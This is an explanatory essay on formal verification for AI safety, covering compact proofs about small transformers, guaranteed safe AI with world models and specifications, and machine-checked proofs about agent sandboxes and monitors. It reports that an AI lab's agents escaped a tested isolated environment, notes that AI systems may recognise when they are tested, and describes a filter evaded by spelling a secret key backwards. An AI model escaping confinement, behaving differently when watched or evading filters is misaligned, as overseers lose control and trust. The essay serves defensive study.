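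Announcements can blur these boundaries. In October 2025, two companies said they had worked together to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation was done correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but the system still turned out to have a bug. OpenAI had tested and validated an isolated environment for its agents, but in July 2026 they escaped through a route the tests had not covered.

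### Proofs about trained networks

A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it is safe, and the invariant often states that reason exactly. No programmer chooses a neural network's weights, because training adjusts them until the outputs look right. A prover therefore has to discover why the network works, and there may be no short explanation. Researchers can completely check small networks, such as those for collision avoidance, but language models are far too large for the same methods.

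Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to use such explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). (Gross and Agrawal later worked on the 123 libraries.) They trained very small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, and running the network on all of them proves exactly how often it is right. A shorter proof uses the explanation that the network gives most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The prover then only has to bound how far the weights depart from this description.

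The researchers found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, the many small errors in the weights that follow no pattern. These errors mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that cannot describe them has to allow for all of them adding up. That allowance grows as errors pass from one part of the network to the next, which is discouraging for models with dozens of layers.

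These proofs also guarantee an accuracy rate, not the absence of failures. If a proof shows that the network is right on at least 95% of the 17 million inputs, the network may still be wrong on up to 840,000. Such a proof would give a better guarantee than any sample can, because it has no chance of error.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a broader programme in which developers of high-stakes AI systems would supply a proof instead of a record of tests. The proof requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Because the world is uncertain, the guarantee may be a limit on the probability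 of harm.

The argument for the proposal is that testing becomes less informative as AI systems become more capable, because they meet situations that nobody tested and may recognise when they are being tested. A proof avoids both problems and may not even require understanding the AI system, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir that can hold 1,000 units of water. Each hour, up to 30 units flow in, and the gate can release up to 40. If the level is above 970 at the start of an hour, a simple rule overrides the AI and opens the gate fully. The invariant is that the level is at most 1,000.

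- If the level is 970 or less, it rises by at most 30, so it ends the hour at 1,000 or less.
- If the level is above 970, at most 30 units come in and 40 go out, so it falls by at least 10.

If the reservoir starts at or below 1,000 units, it never overflows, whatever the AI does. The proof holds even for a system that is trying to cause a flood.

Both usual objections to guaranteed safe AI apply even here. The world model may be wrong, for example because a storm brings in 50 units an hour. The specification may leave out something important, such as a village downstream that floods when the gate opens fully. Chip designers know exactly what counts as a correct division, and they still rely on simulation to check complex chips as a whole. The difficulties are much greater for harms involving people, because nobody has an equation that predicts what a reader will do with a paragraph of text.

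Part of the reply is to use a pessimistic model. The engineers could assume an inflow of up to 38 units and open the gate above 962, which would waste some water but let the dam survive worse storms. They could also measure the inflow and hand control to people when it exceeds the assumed limit. If the inflow can stay above 40, no rule for this gate will work, and the engineers will be unable to complete a proof, so they can discover the problem before the dam fails. Writing the assumptions down also helps, because a critic can then dispute the figure of 30 units. The assumptions behind "we tested it for two months and nothing happened" are much harder to find.

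This is persuasive for reservoirs and other systems with a few measurable quantities. It is much less persuasive for a general chatbot's replies, because the same advice about a toxic chemical may protect a factory worker or help a poisoner. A specification of "harmful" would have to account for who is reading and why, and the world model would have to predict what the reader does next.

Narrower claims about language models can be easy to prove, but often because something outside the model enforces them. Suppose a chatbot knows a secret key, and a filter blocks every reply that contains it. A short proof about the filter then shows that no reply contains the key. But the model can still reveal the key by spelling it backwards, and the proof remains valid. Blocking every reply from which someone could work out the key runs into the problem of specifying harm again.

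Progress in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been on proofs about ordinary software, and AI has made these proofs far easier to produce. For language models themselves, the results still cover only parts of a model, such as bounds on single layers of GPT-2 near a few sample texts. Easier proofs do help when a model's output is itself a program. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. This requires a specification for each program but no guarantee about the AI.

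Machine-checked proofs also help with the software that confines an AI agent. Kang and Kim warn that a monitor blocks only what passes through it, so engineers still have to show that every way out of the environment passes through the monitor. If the ways out are few enough to list, engineers can check them all, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the real system. Such a proof could rule out a repeat of a particular kind of escape, but it would not stop a reply that gives a user a nerve agent recipe, because the environment has to allow replies to users.
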